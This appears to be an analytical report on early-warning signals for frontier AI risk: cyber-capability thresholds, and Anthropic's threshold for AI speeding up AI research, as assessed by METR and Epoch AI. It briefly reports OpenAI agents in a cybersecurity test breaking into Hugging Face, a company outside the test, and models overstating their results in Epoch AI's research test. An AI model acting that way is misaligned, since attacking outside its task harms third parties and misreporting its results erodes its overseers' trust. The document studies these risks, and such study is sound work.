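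After its first alert, Google tested more often, strengthened its safeguards and prepared harder challenges before the old ones became useless. This is the clearest case of someone acting on one of these signals. Those steps protected against misuse of Gemini, but they could not help software companies prepare for another developer's model.

The rest of the industry had also recognised the risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that every member's safety framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting and testing thresholds for this risk can be hard. Anthropic took the most consequential step, restricting Mythos Preview, only after it had developed the model. Afterwards IAPS was still urging policymakers to treat AI hacking as a national security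 risk requiring urgent action, which suggests that it thought the earlier signals had not prompted them to do enough.

### How long the head start would last

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders some time before attackers could get a similar model, though how much depended on how soon rivals released one. When Anthropic announced the model, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release one with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

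With ten attempts each, the difference between 2 successes and 3 is too small to show which model is better. GPT-5.5 also did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks. On this evidence, Anthropic's forecast was wrong by at least five months.

Epoch AI's later comparison is more favourable to Anthropic's forecast because it uses the stronger version of the model and benchmarks with room for higher scores. It puts Mythos Preview about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks later, so the gap between the two models was three to four months of ordinary progress. A rival that started from GPT-5.5 and improved at the usual rate would have matched Mythos Preview around August, about four months after the announcement and still before the earliest date in Anthropic's range. Both of Epoch AI's estimates have wide intervals, so the forecast may have been less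 wrong than this suggests.

No cyber catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 by the time Epoch AI published its review in June. This is weak evidence that models this capable are safe, because only a few weeks had passed and GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at exploitation than the April version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI still expected wide access to Mythos-level models to cause many more successful attacks unless organisations fixed flaws much faster.

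### The European duty to name a date

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk tier above the highest any of their models has reached. This is more specific than an alert, which means that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test and is hard to prove wrong. Regulators can compare an estimated date with what happens and learn which developers' estimates tend to be late.

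The duty also falls on the people with the best information. An outsider extending Epoch AI's trend would have predicted Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability for November 2026. Anthropic had an early version of the model before April and could measure its ability directly. If it had updated its estimate then, regulators could have had some warning that public benchmarks didn't provide.

But each developer estimates dates only for its own models. Even a perfect forecast from Google about Gemini would not have revealed Anthropic's upcoming announcement, and the progress Anthropic forecast for its rivals was too slow. Someone would have to collect the estimates and use the earliest one for each risk. Even then, a software company would benefit only if regulators could pass on the warning without exposing a developer's plans.

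### Two events outside the tests

All these measurements concern what a model can do when someone directs it to attack a target the testers have chosen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in had more to do with the agents' behaviour than with any new ability. Hugging Face could have inferred from a higher score on a hacking benchmark that such agents could do serious damage, but not that they would attack a company outside the test.

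On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

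The benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index could hardly have predicted this. They mostly consist of puzzles with planted weaknesses and programs with known flaws, because grading requires knowing what counts as success, so they cannot include weaknesses that nobody has found. Progress in pure mathematics was probably a better clue, but the index includes no mathematics benchmarks. Google's critical levels for hacking describe attacks on organisations, not discoveries about the codes that those organisations all rely on.

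## AI speeding up AI research: Anthropic's warning threshold

Faster progress shortens the lead time of any warning, so a sudden speed-up would shorten all lead times at once. AI systems that do AI research could cause such a speed-up, because faster research produces better models, which may speed up research again. Anthropic watches for this with a threshold on the rate of progress, whereas Google's alerts for hacking go off when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability.

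The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling more dangerous models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

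The words "fastest sustained" make the threshold harder to reach. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models' scores rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Measured against the slower rate, progress had nearly doubled before AI was doing much research.

Anthropic also has an early-warning level, which its models can cross while the risk of a catastrophe is still low. In 2026 the company assessed where it stood relative to this level three times, using different evidence each time.

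### The February survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The report relied on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also drew on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, none of which were public.

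METR reviewed the report and thought its evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The sample size alone is a serious problem. Suppose that 17% of Anthropic's technical staff thought a model could replace a researcher. A random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Their answers would be the ones that mattered if they were the people who used the model most skilfully.

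METR's other objection was that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could automate all of it. The July threshold covers that case. METR still accepted the February conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field suggested that the model couldn't do so. Some of that evidence became available only after the model's release, so it could confirm that the release had been safe but came too late to warn of any danger beforehand.

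### How one model can change the slope

For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic used the trend in AECI, its internal version of the ECI. Anthropic chose a break point, fitted one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divided the slopes:

slope ratio = points per year after the break / points per year before it

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. For Mythos Preview the ratio was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Both figures come from the same scores, but the first is below the doubling in the July policy and the second is more than twice that level.

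A single new model can cause this when the second line is short. Suppose that models have been improving by 15 points a year. Model A scores 150, model B scores 155 four months later, and both are exactly on the trend. Two months after B, model C scores 162.5, which is 5 points above the trend. A line from A to C rises by 12.5 points in six months, or 25 a year, so the ratio is 1.67. A line from B to C rises by 7.5 points in two months, or 45 a year, and the ratio is 3. More generally, if the newest model is *e* points above an old trend of *g* points a year, and the break was *t* years before it:

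slope ratio = 1 + *e*/(*g* × *t*)

The 5 extra points are the same in both cases, but with a later break they are divided by a shorter time. The next model can also change the ratio sharply. If model D comes out two months after C and scores 160, exactly on the old trend, the best-fitting line from B through C and D rises by only 21 points a year, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.4. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where Claude Opus 4.7 came after Mythos Preview and scored near the old trend line.

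Opus 4.7 was probably a smaller model than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't prove that the pace was unchanged. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power for it, later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis also considers whether Anthropic had tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores compared with Epoch AI's. In April, nobody could tell from the trend whether the jump was a one-off or the start of faster progress.

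### Just under two

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and systems.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked out from the private version that one leading indicator put the speed-up at 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is hard to dispute because the measurement is too uncertain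 for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. If progress was twice as fast as before during those weeks, it amounted to about seven months of progress at the old pace.

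### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a larger study of Anthropic on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

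METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The baseline begins around when the public ECI sped up, and starting there is a fair reading of "fastest sustained rate".

| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Growth on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth on AECI, across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
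| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | around 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of ordinary progress in one year. The threshold of 2 is well inside the interval, and if the interval reflects METR's real uncertainty, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The choice of analysis matters even more, since a ratio of 1.1 would mean progress had barely sped up.

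METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's scores may understate how good its earlier models were, which would make its later progress look too steep and the 1.9 figure too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the earlier frontier look too advanced and the 1.4 figure too low. METR's time horizon for public models gives some support to the lower figure. Its doubling time was 89 days (about 2.9 months) in January for models since 2024, and about 3.6 months in November. If the pace of progress had doubled, the doubling time should have halved. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so the comparison is rough.

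The second condition of the threshold concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic would still be short of the threshold on a strict reading, in which AI must cause a full doubling by itself. Cotra reads the policy less strictly and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

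A year of data makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic made one jump or began a steeper climb. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. In METR's version, recent growth is 29 points a year. dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, but thought METR had ruled out a jump with no change in growth rate. Epoch AI had also allowed for both a jump and a change in growth rate in its separate lines for reasoning models.

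A rough calculation supports dprkay's view. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, so a year at the new rate leaves Anthropic about 14 points above the old trend. The Mythos Preview jump was eight months of progress in two, which puts a model six months ahead of the old trend, or 7 to 8 points at the old rate. The jump would then explain about half of the year's extra progress, and faster growth would explain the rest.

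### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows as computing power increases and as researchers make improvements. If each normally supplies half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, improvements must arrive three times as fast to double the total. If improvements normally supply two thirds of the growth, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

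Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't create more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of improvements = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A factor of 10 here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

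Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The match isn't strong evidence, because METR had objected in February that people answer such survey questions badly, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If improvements must come 2.5 times as fast, equal weights require about six times the labour, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The requirement falls to 4 times if labour has 70% of the weight and rises to 21 times if it has 30%.

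Other figures from inside the company are lower or harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim that Mythos Preview had quadrupled productivity. The claim would be true in the relevant sense if having its AI were worth as much to Anthropic as having staff who could each do four hours of work in one. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely. If Redwood Research was right, and Cotra's factor of 10 is right for the autumn, the speed-up more than doubled in about half a year.

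Cotra warns that a speed-up of this size could compound, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But she also argues that Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so as ideas get harder to find, AI must help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

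### The models nobody outside can see

METR could detect a speed-up partly because its graph included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa explains that METR dated each of these to when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress at Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people.) He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's report on a recent Haiku model, to 1.9.

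Some of the internal models may add little new information. dprkay points out that two of them have the same dates as public models and scores that differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress. Each may be another version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. If so, counting both versions as separate evidence would make the trend look more certain than it is.

A more basic problem for outsiders who track only released models is that the models helping with research are internal, so a company could pass a threshold months before any public score showed it. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's internal models or get the chance to, and relied on Anthropic's records and its staff's explanations.

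### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to say when this happened. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

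Anyone can redraw the public AECI graph, as dprkay did, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores behind it or check the 80% that METR attributes to AI. Whether the second condition holds depends on that percentage. The finding about bottlenecks is equally hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even full access might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to put it together.

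METR disclosed other weaknesses of the process. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

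The study was still a large improvement on what the public had before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that most information about AI and its risks had come from AI companies themselves. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. His commentary on the August document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review but had not. The nearest substitute for reproducing METR's estimate would be for a second team to make its own estimate from the same evidence.

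### A speed-up shows late

The slope of AECI can show an acceleration only after the acceleration has produced better models. If the rate doubles from 15 points a year, the best model will be less than 4 points above the old trend line after three months. A single unusually strong or weak release can easily produce or hide a gap of that size. In Epoch AI's simulations, a break in the trend took two to three months to detect, and false alarms were common.

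Scores change only after a further delay, because employees must learn to use a new model, their faster work must lead to improvements, and those improvements must go into the next training run. If people start working differently in January, the effect may first appear in the score of a model released that summer.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, on Todd's blog, looked at revenue as well as capabilities in spring 2026, when it was too early to tell. The revenue of frontier AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total revenue growth would speed up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which raised Anthropic's share of the total. If the two started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined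 revenue would grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

Expert forecasts did not give early warning either. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. The top of Greenblatt's range, 1.3 times, is now the lowest speed-up that METR would find unsurprising. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that research was getting faster. Six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

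The policy allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it expects. Forecasting one requires signals that change before benchmark scores do, and METR recommended in February that Anthropic report some of these. In November, Anthropic redacted the best candidates, such as the rate at which researchers find improvements.

### The test of inventing a training method

The strongest public evidence against a dramatic speed-up is a direct test described in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method, and still did not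 fully solve the task.

The last detail shows why such a test is hard to maintain. Once researchers publish a method, it can enter the training data of later models, so each comparison needs a new human discovery that the models cannot have read about. One discovery is also a small sample, because a model that fails to find one method might still find another.

METR's findings agree with Epoch AI's on what AI cannot do. AI at Anthropic was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested had failed to design useful evaluations.

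All of this is compatible with AI greatly speeding up human researchers. In Kwa's simple model of research, people become ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the tasks and they do the rest. Inventing a new training method could well belong to the remaining 10%. Much of the 90% is writing code, running experiments and finding errors, which AI does well. Epoch AI's result is evidence that AI could not soon continue the work without people. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's internal models, which are stronger than Fable 5 and can use far more computing power.

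In August, Anthropic said that research was not yet twice as fast. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Either view is defensible on the public figures, but most of the evidence is held by Anthropic, which must also apply the threshold.
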